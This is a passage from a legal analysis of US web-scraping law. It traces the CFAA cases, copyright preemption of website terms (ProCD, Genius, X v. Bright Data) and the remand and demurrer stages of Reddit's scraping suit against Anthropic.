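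*Facebook v. Power Ventures* concerned password-protected pages. Power Ventures ran a site that gathered a person's social media accounts in one place, with that person's permission. In 2008 it used Facebook members' accounts to promote itself to their friends. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked the company's IP addresses, but Power Ventures evaded the block. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that breaking Facebook's terms of use did not by itself violate the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), but that continuing to access the site after the letter did, even with the members' permission. The trial court later awarded Facebook about $80,000 and a permanent injunction.

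The retreat had already begun in criminal cases. In *United States v. Nosal* (2012), the Ninth Circuit declined to treat every violation of a computer owner's policies as a federal crime. The Supreme Court took the same approach for the whole country in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, accepted money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to search for police work. The justices held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to enter that part of the system, whatever his reasons. *What Recent Rulings in 'hiQ v. LinkedIn' and Other Cases Say*, by Farella Braun + Martel, quotes the Court as saying that the government's reading would have made criminals of "millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens".

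The majority described access as a question of whether a gate is up or down. A footnote left open whether only technical barriers can close the gate or whether a contract can too. The case concerned the ban on exceeding authorised access, whereas scraping disputes usually involve access "without authorization", as Fenwick's *HiQ Labs Scrapes by Again* points out. The court therefore did not decide whether a scraper may keep copying public pages after the owner tells it to stop.

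### hiQ's victories over LinkedIn

That question arose in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. Much of this account comes from *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022), an order that Judge Edward Chen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in the case's final months. hiQ, founded in 2012, sold employers information about their own staff. Its product Keeper predicted which employees were likely to leave, and Skill Mapper summarised a workforce's skills. Both relied on profiles that hiQ scraped from LinkedIn, most of which members had made public.

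For several years LinkedIn tolerated hiQ's scraping or failed to notice it. LinkedIn employees attended and spoke at hiQ's conferences and received awards there. Then LinkedIn began to develop a product similar to hiQ's Skill Mapper. After one of the conferences, a senior marketing director at LinkedIn asked about the company's policy on blocking "(soon-to-be) competitors" from scraping. About a month later, on May 23, 2017, LinkedIn sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter. LinkedIn accused hiQ of breaking the user agreement, but threatened legal action under the CFAA, the DMCA, a California computer crime statute and the law of trespass.

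hiQ sued first, in June 2017, asking the court to declare that LinkedIn could not use those laws against it. Chen (2017), in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. Linkedin Corporation*, granted a preliminary injunction that went further than protecting hiQ from a lawsuit. LinkedIn had to withdraw its letter, take down its technical barriers to hiQ's access to public profiles, and put up no new ones. For the time being, a private company had a court-ordered right to scrape another company's website.

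The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction in September 2019. In June 2021 the Supreme Court set that ruling aside and told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider it in light of *Van Buren*, as Proskauer's *Taking Cue from the Supreme Court's Van Buren Decision* describes. The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in April 2022, in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp* (2022). Extending the Supreme Court's gate metaphor, it reasoned that a page anyone with a browser can open has no gate to raise or lower, so the idea of access without authorisation does not apply to it. The court distinguished such pages from Facebook's, which were protected by passwords.

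The judges also doubted that LinkedIn owned any of the scraped data, since members keep the rights in their own profiles. *Once Again, LinkedIn Can't Use CFAA To Stop Unwanted Scraping* (2022), on Eric Goldman's blog, recounts their view that it might be unfair competition for a company to exclude only its potential rivals from data that everybody else could see. They thought that letting such companies choose who may collect public data risked "the possible creation of information monopolies".

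The ruling was a gain for scrapers of public pages. In the western states, reading an open page after receiving a letter forbidding it no longer seemed to be a federal offence, and Breyer's reasoning in *3Taps* lost most of its force. But the judges were reviewing a preliminary injunction. Because hiQ might not survive without it, the company had only to raise "serious questions" about its legal position, a much lower bar than winning at trial. Pattison and colleagues overstate the holding when they write that it settled that access without logging in cannot violate the CFAA. The judges also noted that victims of scraping might have other claims, including trespass, unjust enrichment and breach of contract.

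### The contract defeat

hiQ failed despite the injunction. Its investors withdrew, its employees left, and it could not sign new clients or renew old contracts. It wound down in 2018, although its servers ran into 2019 to finish existing work. hiQ blamed the uncertainty created by LinkedIn's letter, but its records suggest that it was already in trouble. Before the letter arrived, it had less than six months of cash left, and LinkedIn's general defences were blocking at least 99 percent of its scraping attempts. In August 2022 Chen dissolved the injunction because hiQ no longer had a business to protect.

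LinkedIn had meanwhile countersued hiQ for breach of contract, among other things, and discovery revealed that hiQ did more than scrape public profiles. It also paid contractors, whom it called turkers, to log in to LinkedIn and check by hand that it had matched profiles to the right employees. When LinkedIn restricted their accounts, hiQ's training material advised them to create fake ones with fake email addresses. Even on the most generous reading, the appeal rulings did not protect this access, because it required logging in.

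On October 27, 2022, Chen ruled that LinkedIn's user agreement plainly prohibited scraping and fake identities. He rejected hiQ's argument that the agreement allowed copying because another clause warned members that other people could see, copy and use what they posted. He reasoned that warning members that someone may copy their data does not give that person permission to do it with a forbidden tool. hiQ also argued that it was not responsible for the turkers because they were independent contractors, but Chen held that they acted as its agents when they logged in as it had instructed. He also held that LinkedIn did not have to show any loss, because a breach of contract can support nominal damages, a token sum.

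The ruling was a partial win for LinkedIn, though it is often described as a complete one. Chen gave judgment on the fake accounts only. He found that the scraping was a breach but left two of hiQ's defences for a jury. One was waiver, the argument that LinkedIn had given up its right by doing nothing about scraping it knew of. The other was estoppel, which would apply if hiQ had built its business in reasonable reliance on LinkedIn's apparent acceptance. In October 2014 a LinkedIn employee had written that hiQ might be scraping the site and suggested that someone look into it, but nobody did. If a jury had decided that LinkedIn knew about the scraping, the company could have lost the claim because of its years of friendly contact with hiQ. Other websites that let crawlers in for years before objecting face the same risk.

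hiQ Labs and LinkedIn settled in December 2022, before any jury heard the case. The terms were confidential, but the parties asked the court to enter a public judgment, which it did on December 8 (Neuburger, 2022, *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case*). Under their *Stipulation and Proposed Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022), hiQ owed LinkedIn $500,000 and was permanently banned from automated copying of LinkedIn without written permission, whether or not hiQ was logged in. hiQ also accepted liability for trespass to chattels and misappropriation, and conceded that LinkedIn could establish liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

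The deletion terms matter most for AI developers. hiQ had to destroy the profiles it had collected and any software designed to scrape LinkedIn or use data taken from it. An exhibit lists the code repositories, databases and storage folders, including backups and copies on people's own machines. Nobody could use hiQ's code or algorithms to build a new tool for analysing LinkedIn data. The order therefore also covered things that hiQ had made with the copied pages. A plaintiff who wants a court to order the destruction of a trained model could cite it, but it would be a weak precedent, since hiQ agreed to the terms, had no business left to lose and never argued the point before a judge. ZwillGen's *hiQ v. LinkedIn Wrapped Up* (2022) gives the same caution about hiQ's concession on the CFAA, which binds nobody else.

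### Why people remember a victory

The two appeal rulings drew the attention, and both favoured the scraper. The Electronic Frontier Foundation announced a "Victory!", according to the guest post on Eric Goldman's blog. But the rulings covered only whether LinkedIn could probably use the CFAA to stop a company from reading public pages. They did not cover whether hiQ had promised not to scrape, and winning on the CFAA would not help hiQ if it had. Goldman adds in a comment on the post that hiQ had to win on every legal theory to go on scraping, while LinkedIn needed only one. Any website that can plead contract, trespass and unjust enrichment together has the same advantage.

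The contract ruling also left out the policy arguments that had prevailed in the appeals. Chen had worried in 2017 about information monopolies, and the Ninth Circuit agreed with him in 2019 and 2022, but he did not discuss the point in October 2022 when he enforced a private ban on scraping the same data. The difference is defensible. The CFAA is partly a criminal statute, so courts read it narrowly, and a judge considering a preliminary injunction has to weigh the public interest, which is not part of an ordinary contract claim. Still, the ruling let a company use a contract to get much of the control over public data that the appeal judges had thought dangerous.

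hiQ's own lawyers at Farella Braun + Martel maintain that the trend towards open access survived the judgment. That is fair as a description of the CFAA, and a scraper that stays on public pages and accepts no terms may still be safe from a contract claim as well. hiQ could not test this. It had accepted the user agreement when it bought advertising and subscriptions from LinkedIn, it had its own company page there, and it had known about the ban on scraping since at least 2015. In court it disputed whether it had broken the agreement and whether LinkedIn had lost anything, but not that the agreement bound it. Whether a company that never signs up can be bound is the point on which Reddit's contract claim against Anthropic depends. Chen's ruling on the breach also did not consider whether copyright law displaces a website's ban on copying, the argument that defeated much of X Corp.'s case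 against the scraping company Bright Data in 2024.

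## When copyright law overrides terms of service

A scraper that agreed to a site's terms and then broke them can still win in court, because federal copyright law may stop a judge from enforcing them. Most terms of service forbid copying, which the Copyright Act also regulates. Judges therefore have to decide whether the ban is an ordinary contract term or an attempt to claim a right equivalent to copyright. They disagree, so the outcome can depend on where the website sues.

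### Section 301 and the extra element

Until Congress passed the Copyright Act of 1976, state law protected unpublished works and federal law protected published ones. Section 301(a) of the Act ended state protection of unpublished works. Rub (2023) argues in *Copyright and Copying Rights* that this was the section's main purpose, but Congress drafted it more broadly, to preempt every state-law right "equivalent" to the rights copyright gives.

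Courts apply section 301 of the Copyright Act in two steps, as the Second Circuit did in *Genius Media Group Inc. v. Google LLC* (2022). A judge first asks whether the material is of a type that copyright covers, such as writing, music or pictures. The judge then asks whether the plaintiff is asserting a right equivalent to a copyright owner's exclusive rights to reproduce, adapt, distribute, perform or display the work. If both answers are yes, the state-law claim fails.

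The first part covers more than copyright protects. A user name or a three-word comment is usually too unoriginal for copyright, but it is still writing, so a state can't protect it from copying either. Otherwise states could restrict material that Congress had left free for everyone. A website therefore doesn't help its case by pointing out that nobody owns a copyright in its data.

Most of the argument is about the second part of the preemption test, under which a claim survives only if its extra element makes it different in kind from copyright infringement. In the Second Circuit, proof that the copier acted knowingly is not enough, because the plaintiff is still complaining about copying. A trespass to chattels claim does differ in kind, because the plaintiff must prove harm to a computer. Contract claims are harder to classify. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant made a promise,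 which a copyright owner never has to do, but if the defendant promised only not to copy, breaking the promise is the same act as infringing the copyright.

Section 301 can also determine which court hears the case. Genius sued in a New York state court, and the defendants used the preemption argument to move the case to federal court, which then dismissed it. Anthropic tried to move Reddit's lawsuit to federal court with the same argument and failed.

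### ProCD and Genius

ProCD, a software company, spent more than $10 million compiling a database from over 3,000 telephone directories. It sold the database on disc to the public for about $150 and charged businesses more. Copyright probably didn't protect the listings, so ProCD relied on a licence that limited the cheap version to non-commercial use. The licence appeared on the screen every time the software ran. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the cheap version in 1994 and sold access to the listings online for less than ProCD's commercial price.

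In *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg*, Judge Easterbrook (1996) enforced ProCD's licence, writing for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. He reasoned that a copyright is "a right against the world", while a contract generally affects only the people who make it, so someone who found a ProCD disc in the street would not be bound by the licence. He also gave the example of a customer who promises to return a rented video in two days, a promise he thought section 301 of the Copyright Act plainly did not override.

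Courts that follow *ProCD* treat the promise itself as the extra element that saves a contract claim from preemption. Judge Easterbrook, who wrote the opinion, was more careful and declined to hold that anything labelled a contract escapes preemption. He noted that ProCD's licence took nothing out of the public domain, because anyone could still copy the phone books ProCD had used.

The Second Circuit reached the opposite result in the *Genius* case. Genius, a website where music fans transcribe song lyrics, accused LyricFind of copying its transcriptions and licensing them to Google, which displayed them in search results and so drew visitors away from Genius. It sued for breach of its terms of service and for unfair competition. Like Easterbrook, it argued that a contract requires both sides to agree and binds only them.

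The judges held that Genius was really complaining about unauthorised copying, and that the right to control copying belongs to copyright owners. Genius didn't own the lyrics and displayed them under a licence from music publishers. It also argued that it was protecting the labour and money it had put into the transcriptions, but its complaint was about the copied text. The unfair competition claim failed for the same reason.

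*Genius* is limited as authority because it is a summary order, which has no precedential effect, and because the judges confined it to the facts that Genius had pleaded. But a published Second Circuit ruling from 2019 had also favored preemption, and Rub thinks the two rulings together may mark a turning point. Rub counts more than 350 decisions on whether section 301 preempts a contract claim. Four federal appeals courts have clearly adopted the *ProCD* approach, and three more, including the Ninth Circuit, have come very close. Before the Second Circuit, only the Sixth had taken the opposite view.

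If the cooking forum from the earlier example could prove that a developer accepted its terms, a court in Chicago would probably enforce the ban on copying recipes, but a court in New York would probably rule that copyright law overrides it.

Genius asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter. The US Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there, criticised the idea that copyright law categorically bars suits over a promise not to copy, but advised the justices not to take the case, according to Complete Music Update. The Court declined to hear it, leaving in place what Dinsmore's *Supreme Court Declines to Resolve $50 Million Genius Lawsuit* describes as a 20-year split.

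The Second Circuit's reasoning threatens useful promises not to copy, such as confidentiality agreements about facts that copyright doesn't protect. *ProCD* has a different weakness, which is its distinction between parties to a contract and strangers. Field, who agrees with the result in that case, objects that this distinction means little when the contract binds every possible buyer. Website terms go further, and many claim to bind everyone who opens a page.

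### X Corp. v. Bright Data

X Corp. owns the social network X, formerly Twitter, and sells its data to software developers through a paid interface. Bright Data, an Israeli company, scrapes X and sells the same kind of data, along with tools and proxy servers that let customers do their own scraping. X Corp. sued Bright Data in 2023 for breach of contract, trespass to chattels, unjust enrichment and several other claims. On May 9, 2024, Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California dismissed the entire complaint in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*.

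X won the argument that Bright Data was bound by its terms, a point website owners usually struggle with. Bright Data had opened an X account by 2016 but said it had since closed the account and was no longer bound. Alsup held that closing the account made no difference, because Bright Data was a sophisticated company that knew the terms and kept scraping. His reasoning resembles the Second Circuit's in *Register.com v. Verio* and would help any website suing an AI developer that has read the site's terms.

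Alsup then separated X's complaint about access to its computers from its complaint about the copying of its data. The access claims failed because X gave no facts to show harm. It only recited the legal requirements for trespass and said that scraping reduced its server capacity. When Alsup asked at the hearing whether X could say that Bright Data was intruding, X's lawyer answered "we can't". Alsup noted that a scraper may burden a server less than a browser does, because it may need one item from a page where a browser loads dozens.

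The contract claim over access failed for the same reason. Alsup required damage caused by the forbidden access. Judge Chen had accepted nominal damages in the LinkedIn case, so judges of the same court seem to disagree about whether a plaintiff can sue over a harmless breach.

For the copying claims, Alsup turned to conflict preemption, which comes from the constitutional rule that federal law prevails over state law. Under Section 301, a court compares two rights to decide whether they are equivalent, whereas under conflict preemption it decides whether enforcing the state claim would obstruct Congress's goals. A contract claim can therefore pass the extra-element test and still fail, so Alsup could rule against X without deciding whether a promise counts as an extra element.

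Alsup's argument begins with X's own terms, which tell users that they own what they post and give X a non-exclusive licence to use it. Such a licence lets X use the posts but not stop others from using them. Yet X's terms also forbid anyone to copy the posts without X's permission. Alsup wrote that X "wants it both ways", because it claims the power to exclude others without demanding ownership or an exclusive licence, which would have endangered its legal protection from liability for what its users publish.

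He found that this arrangement conflicts with the Copyright Act in several ways. A photographer who posts a picture on X keeps the right to decide who may copy it, but X's claims would give X a veto. The claims would abolish fair use on the platform, since a critic who lawfully quotes a post would need X's permission. They would also cover likes, user names and short comments, which Congress left free for anyone to copy.

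Alsup concluded that X would "entrench its own private copyright system". He was worried about standard terms that claimed to bind hundreds of millions of users, not a contract negotiated between two companies. X's terms therefore worked much like the right against the world that Easterbrook described. Easterbrook was also reassured that a rival could compile its own telephone listings, but a rival can't easily get the posts on X from anywhere else.

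Alsup suggested in the ruling that the Copyright Act would not preempt a platform's claim to protect its users' privacy, because privacy is not the purpose of copyright. X instead complained that scraping interfered with its own sales of the data.

### The amended complaint and the settlement

X's first attempt to amend its complaint failed because its lawyers had a conflict of interest. New lawyers supplied the missing facts. X now alleged that each scraper burdened its servers at least a million times more than an ordinary user. It said scrapers made up 3 to 5 percent of total traffic, but 10 to 20 percent at some moments and 99 percent of the requests to some parts of the site. X said it had to buy 10 to 20 percent more server capacity because of them, at a cost of over $100 million a year, and its servers still sometimes failed. It also alleged that nobody could scrape on Bright Data's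 scale without large numbers of fake accounts.

In an order of November 26, also titled *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), Alsup let the access claims go ahead, including trespass and breach of contract. Bright Data argued that buying extra servers is a cost of preventing harm, which does not count as harm under *Intel v. Hamidi*. Alsup answered that the spending measured how far scraping had impaired the original servers, though no court ever tested X's figures. He also let X add claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and section 1201 of the DMCA, without ruling on their merits because Bright Data had not yet opposed them.

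Alsup rejected the copying claims again, this time without leave to amend. He compared X to a historian whose book combines his own words with facts and other people's quotations. If a second historian takes only the facts and quotations, the first may feel cheated, but copyright law does not protect his labour in collecting them.

X claimed damages for interference with its contracts, measured by the fees that Bright Data's customers would have paid for X's own data service if they had been unable to get access. Bright Data objected that this was the preempted copying claim in another form. Alsup allowed the damages theory to proceed but warned that it might fail. If other judges accept it, a platform could recover the market price of its data by suing over how the scraper gained access. Preemption would then affect how lawyers draft complaints more than how much developers pay.

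Bright Data countersued X under antitrust law in December 2024 (*Catching Up on the Heavyweight Scraping Battle Between X and Bright Data*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, 2025). It alleged that X was restricting public data partly to help Elon Musk's AI company xAI and its chatbot Grok. Judge Alsup let most of these claims proceed in April 2025 (*X Must Face AI Antitrust Lawsuit From Israeli Data Scraper*, Bloomberg Law, 2025). One of them concerned a term that barred X's data customers from ever buying from a company that scrapes X's public pages (*X Corp. must face US antitrust claims in data-scraping case, judge rules*, MLex, 2025).

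The companies reported a settlement in principle that June, and Alsup paused the case while they finished it, according to *X Nears Deal In Contract, Antitrust Fight With Data Scraper* (Eslinger, 2025). A settlement leaves no Ninth Circuit ruling on whether Alsup was right about copyright. Other judges may find his reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

### Meta v. Bright Data

Meta had also sued Bright Data for scraping Facebook and Instagram, and lost its contract claim on a narrower ground four months before Alsup's first ruling. Farella Braun + Martel's *Major Decision Affects Law of Scraping and Online Data Collection* reports that Meta's terms forbade users to collect data "using automated means". Bright Data conceded that the terms bound it while it had accounts on both sites. It said that it scraped only pages visible without logging in.

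Meta argued that the ban covered those pages too, since every visitor to Facebook uses its servers. Judge Chen, who had decided the LinkedIn case, disagreed on January 23, 2024. He read the terms as rules for people using their accounts, and found that they "do not bar logged-off scraping of public data" (*Facebook suffers big loss in lawsuit against data scraping company*, 2024). Meta also lacked adequate evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in, according to Courthouse News.

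In the Meta case, the court interpreted the company's terms, which did not cover logged-out scraping, and did not rely on copyright law. Meta could redraft the terms to cover everyone who opens a page, as X's terms already did, but it would then face the objection that defeated X, that such broad terms resemble a private copyright. It would also have to show that visitors without accounts had agreed to the terms. An AI developer that collects public pages without logging in benefits from both rulings. Skadden (2024) noted that the X decision is significant for companies that rely on their terms of use to stop scraping, at a time when some of them accuse AI developers of taking their data.

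### The platforms' reply

Platforms answer that they are defending interests copyright was never meant to protect, since they store the posts, pay for the servers and make promises to users about their data. Eslinger (2025) reports in *X Says It Doesn't Owe Rivals 'Free Ride' In Data Scraping Row* that X, in its defence against the antitrust claims, argued that it does not have to let rivals "free ride" on its platform.

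Rub's essay offers the best scholarly support for this position. Rub argues that contracts have always regulated copying, including copying of information that copyright doesn't protect. The creator of a database of facts has little else to rely on. If courts refuse to enforce a promise not to copy, companies may collect less data or share it with fewer people. Rub also points out that scraping can undermine users' privacy.

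Courts have been receptive to the argument about server burden, but only after X quantified that burden. They have mostly rejected the argument from investment, since the Supreme Court held in 1991 that effort alone does not qualify a work for copyright, and Judge Alsup refused to let a contract restore protection based on effort for an entire social network.

Privacy is the most serious of the three. X told the court that it cannot ensure a user's deleted post disappears once an anonymous scraper has a copy, and that this prevents it from meeting its duties under California's privacy law. It also said that it screens its customers, while Bright Data seemed willing to sell to anyone. Alsup replied that these would be good reasons to sue over privacy violations, which X had not done, and that X was happy to see users' posts copied "so long as it gets paid". That is a fair description of X's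 lawsuit but less convincing as a general answer, because a platform can sell access and still protect its users by writing deletion duties into its licences, as Reddit does. Courts have yet to decide whether a contract claim seeking only to enforce such duties would escape preemption.

### The critics' case

The simplest criticism is that platforms are trying to enforce rights that belong to their users. Techdirt's *Musk's ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024) makes this point about X, which wanted to stop others from scraping posts that its users wrote. Users can't override the platform's ban if they want their posts copied, and they have no say when the platform sells them.

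Critics also worry about contract suits against defendants with few resources. X brought similar claims against two nonprofits that scraped tweets to study hate speech. It lost in the trial court and appealed. At a hearing in September 2026, Ninth Circuit judges appeared sceptical, and one questioned X's contract damages (Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*). Since fair use is no defence to a contract claim, such researchers would have to argue that copyright law preempts the claim, which few research groups can afford to do. The guest post on Eric Goldman's blog notes that companies trying to stop scraping rarely face an opponent with the resources to resist, as Bright Data had. Many scrapers with fewer resources probably give up before any judge considers preemption.

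Davis Polk, a law firm that advises companies that write such terms, warns that Alsup's logic isn't limited to bans on scraping, so any contract term restricting the use of data a company doesn't own could be at risk. That reading may be too broad, since Alsup exempted negotiated contracts, but it would matter to companies that pass users' data to business customers under standard terms.

Preemption does not require a site to let scrapers in, and Alsup stressed that X may still block them by technical means. It also does not protect scrapers who use fake accounts. LinkedIn sued two software companies over such accounts in October 2025, and by September 2026 it had a court-approved deal that requires them to stop the scraping and delete the data (Smalley, 2026, *LinkedIn wins court order blocking mass scraping of user data*).

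Much therefore depends on how the plaintiff frames the complaint:

| The complaint | How it tends to fare | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| "You copied our pages, and our terms forbid it" | Fails under *Genius* and Alsup's rulings; tends to survive where courts follow *ProCD* | Whether a promise counts as an extra element, and who owns the content |
| "You profited from our content" | Usually fails if copying is the only wrong | Whether the scraper did anything besides copy |
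| "Your requests overloaded our servers" | Survives | Facts about load, failures and cost |
| "You used fake accounts or evaded our limits" | Survives | Evidence that the scraper logged in or disguised itself |
| "You put our users' privacy at risk" | Untested | Whether the suit seeks protection for users or lost fees |
| "You broke the licence we negotiated" | Likely to survive | Whether the two sides actually bargained |

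## Suits over scraping and access against AI developers

Reddit's suit against Anthropic contains nearly every complaint that earlier plaintiffs made against scrapers. Reddit accuses Anthropic of copying its pages in breach of its terms, profiting from them, burdening its servers, bypassing its safeguards and endangering its users' privacy. LinkedIn and X had made similar accusations against companies that analysed or resold their data, whereas Anthropic trains AI models.

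### What Reddit alleges

Reddit's posts suit AI training partly because users vote on them. In 2021 Anthropic researchers, including chief executive Dario Amodei, paired Reddit comment threads and labelled the one whose last comment had more votes as the better of the two. They prepared 1.1 million pairs to train a preference model, which predicts which of two replies people would prefer. Reddit cites their paper as proof that Anthropic was already using its content without permission. The paper is good evidence of use but weaker evidence of a broken contract, because researchers could also download archives of Reddit posts compiled by other people, without visiting the site.

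The best-known allegation is that Anthropic's bots visited Reddit more than 100,000 times after a spokesperson said in July 2024 that the company had blocked its crawler from the site. Claims Journal (2025) describes these as attempts to access Reddit's data, whereas Reddit's motion describes actual access. A blocked request would give Anthropic no text to train on, though it could still show that the company ignored a refusal. The spokesperson mentioned only crawling, and a developer may also run bots that fetch a page when a user asks for it, so Reddit will have to show which bots made the visits.

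For a site with more than 100 million daily users, 100,000 visits is very few. Spread over the months between the statement and the lawsuit, it comes to about 300 a day, whereas Bidder's Edge sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day. At the prices assumed for the cooking forum, delivering the pages would have cost Reddit about $10. The figure is much more useful to Reddit as evidence that Anthropic's statement was false than as proof of damage. The larger loss Reddit claims is the licence fee Anthropic never paid.

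### The fight over which court

Reddit sued Anthropic in San Francisco Superior Court, relying only on California law. Both companies have their headquarters in the city, so Anthropic could not move the case to federal court on the ground that the parties came from different states. Instead, it had to show that the dispute was really about federal law. On July 3, 2025, it removed the case, arguing that copyright law preempted the claims for breach of contract, unjust enrichment and interference, and parts of the unfair competition claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit’s AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025). Anthropic did not include the trespass claim in this argument.

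Mediation on August 1 failed, and the companies went back to arguing about the forum. In asking for the case to return to state court, Reddit's lawyers compared the site to a bookshop. They wrote that whether Anthropic may steal books from the shop is a different question from whether it may train on books it acquired lawfully. The comparison assumes what Reddit has to prove. Reading a public web page doesn't remove anything from the site, so it is wrongful only if it breaches a contract, violates a statute or damages a server. According to Bloomberg Government, Anthropic answered in September that the suit was a "quintessential" copyright claim, which Reddit had relabelled because it doesn't own its users' posts.

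Removal to federal court depended on an unusual doctrine called complete preemption. A plaintiff who brings only state claims can normally keep the case in state court, even if the defendant has a federal defence that would defeat every claim, because judges look only at what the plaintiff has pleaded. Complete preemption is the exception. It applies where Congress has displaced a type of state claim so thoroughly that courts treat it as federal from the start. The Supreme Court has recognised this effect in only three statutes, which concern labour contracts, employee benefits and the interest that banks charge. The Ninth Circuit has never decided whether the Copyright Act also has this effect. Trial judges there have applied the two-part test for ordinary preemption under section 301.

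Anthropic also had to overcome a presumption against removal, because a federal judge must send a case back to state court if there is any doubt about the right to remove it. Judge Trina Thompson had already issued a tentative order in Reddit's favour when she heard the parties on March 24, 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Primed to Remand Reddit’s Anthropic AI Scraping Suit* (2026), she pressed Anthropic's lawyer, Ragesh Tangri, on his argument that scraping is equivalent to copying. Rijo reports from the transcript that Anthropic's counsel agreed with her that the terms ban scraping but do not keep bots out altogether. This concession let Reddit describe its terms as rules about how visitors behave on the site, though Anthropic could still argue that letting a bot read a page but not keep the text amounts to a ban on copying.

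### The extra element in each claim

Thompson signed a twelve-page order on March 28, and the court entered it two days later. She accepted that Reddit's posts are the kind of material that copyright covers. The result then depended on whether each claim required something beyond copying, and she found that all five did. The summaries by Loeb & Loeb and Crowell & Moring set out her reasons:

| Claim | Reddit's allegation | Extra element |
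|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Anthropic scraped the site and exploited its content commercially without permission | The user agreement restricts methods of access and protects Reddit's technical infrastructure |
| Unjust enrichment | Anthropic took for nothing what its competitors pay for | Anthropic bypassed technical safeguards, broke access rules and misrepresented its compliance |
| Trespass to chattels | Anthropic's bots exceeded their permission and reduced server capacity | The same conduct as for unjust enrichment |
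| Interference with contract | Anthropic made it harder for Reddit to keep its privacy promises to users | The claim protects users' privacy, which has nothing to do with reproducing or distributing works |
| Unfair competition | Anthropic acted unlawfully, unfairly and fraudulently | Trespass and interference, an unfair advantage from misappropriated content, and a false claim to honour robots.txt |

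Thompson's reasoning on contract is easier to defend for Reddit's rules on how bots may enter its site, which have little to do with copyright, than for its ban on commercial exploitation of its content. Copyright owners can already control commercial copying. In X's case, which involved a similar mix, Judge Alsup separated the complaint about access from the complaint about copying and rejected only the copying complaint. Thompson let Reddit's whole contract claim proceed.

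The ruling on unjust enrichment was the most surprising. Other judges of the same federal court had already dismissed unjust enrichment claims by programmers and artists over AI training as preempted. Thompson distinguished Reddit's claim because it alleged evasion and misrepresentation. But a plaintiff can add such allegations to almost any complaint about scraping, since most sites have some safeguard to evade. If those allegations are enough to avoid preemption, it will stop only plaintiffs whose sites are completely open.

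The interference claim could matter more to developers than its place in the complaint suggests, because a contract binds only its parties, while this tort reaches an outsider who knows about a contract and deliberately disrupts it. If Reddit wins on it, Reddit's promise to its users about deletion would in effect bind a developer that never accepted Reddit's terms. Reddit still has to show a disruption. It describes its promises partly as a duty to impose safeguards when it licenses content, and Anthropic can answer that Reddit never licensed anything to it and so never broke that promise. Reddit can reply that California courts also count conduct that makes a contract more expensive or difficult to perform. Reddit's list of acts also includes refusing to sign a licence, which is hard to see as a wrong because nobody has a general duty to buy one.

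The fraud part of Reddit's unfair competition claim depends on Anthropic's public statements that it honoured robots.txt and had stopped crawling Reddit. A developer that had said nothing on either point would not face this part of the claim. A ruling for Reddit would therefore make developers' voluntary statements enforceable and give their lawyers a reason to recommend making fewer of them.

### Why the remand did not decide liability

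A remand order decides where a case will be heard, but Thompson wrote parts of hers as if she were deciding who was right. Rijo quotes her finding that the two companies are "contractually bound by Reddit's User Agreement" and her statement that Reddit "has met its burden of proof" on the disruption of its contracts. Nobody had yet given evidence on either point, so the findings rest on Reddit's allegations. The burden on this motion was also Anthropic's, not Reddit's.

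The order also leaves open Anthropic's main defence, preemption. Complete preemption concerns jurisdiction, while ordinary preemption is a defence that a state judge can accept. Reddit relied on this distinction when it argued that even a good preemption defence would not entitle Anthropic to a federal court. The state judge considers the defence afresh, without the presumption that helped Reddit in federal court. Federal law generally bars appeals from remand orders, so no higher court will review Thompson's reasoning.

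Alsup rejected X's copying claims on the theory of conflict preemption, which never gives a defendant the right to remove a case to federal court. Thompson therefore had no reason to decide whether Reddit's terms obstruct the goals of copyright law. Anthropic's best argument may be that they do, because Reddit, like X, leaves the ownership of posts with its users, takes a licence and then claims the power to exclude others. Reddit answers that it also protects those users, which Alsup thought might have made a difference if X had sued on that ground.

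Crowell & Moring tells its clients that preemption "may not shield AI companies" from state claims over training data. The order supports that advice as a warning, though the firm adds that the outcome of such claims remains to be seen.

### The demurrer

After the case returned to San Francisco Superior Court, Anthropic filed a demurrer, a request to dismiss a case because the alleged facts, even if true, do not amount to a valid claim. According to MLex's *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues* (2026), it argued that Reddit wants to enforce rights "equivalent to, but in conflict with" those under the Copyright Act. That wording covers both section 301 and Alsup's conflict theory. Anthropic also argued that Reddit had not alleged enough facts to support any claim.

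Judge Harold Kahn heard the demurrer on August 12, 2026. The argument lasted nearly two hours, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Miller reported in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (2026) that Kahn questioned the parties intensively and seemed receptive to Reddit's privacy argument, but gave no sign of how he would rule. Six weeks after the hearing, Rijo wrote that Anthropic had not yet had to answer Reddit's allegations on the merits.

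Kahn can rule differently on each of the five claims. If only the privacy argument persuades him, the interference claim could go ahead while the claims about copying fail. Reddit would keep its lawsuit but might lose its best route to a licence fee, because the harm from breaking a promise about deleted posts is different from the price of the posts. Losing that route might matter less if Reddit mainly wants an injunction, since a developer that must honour deletions would probably need Reddit's cooperation.

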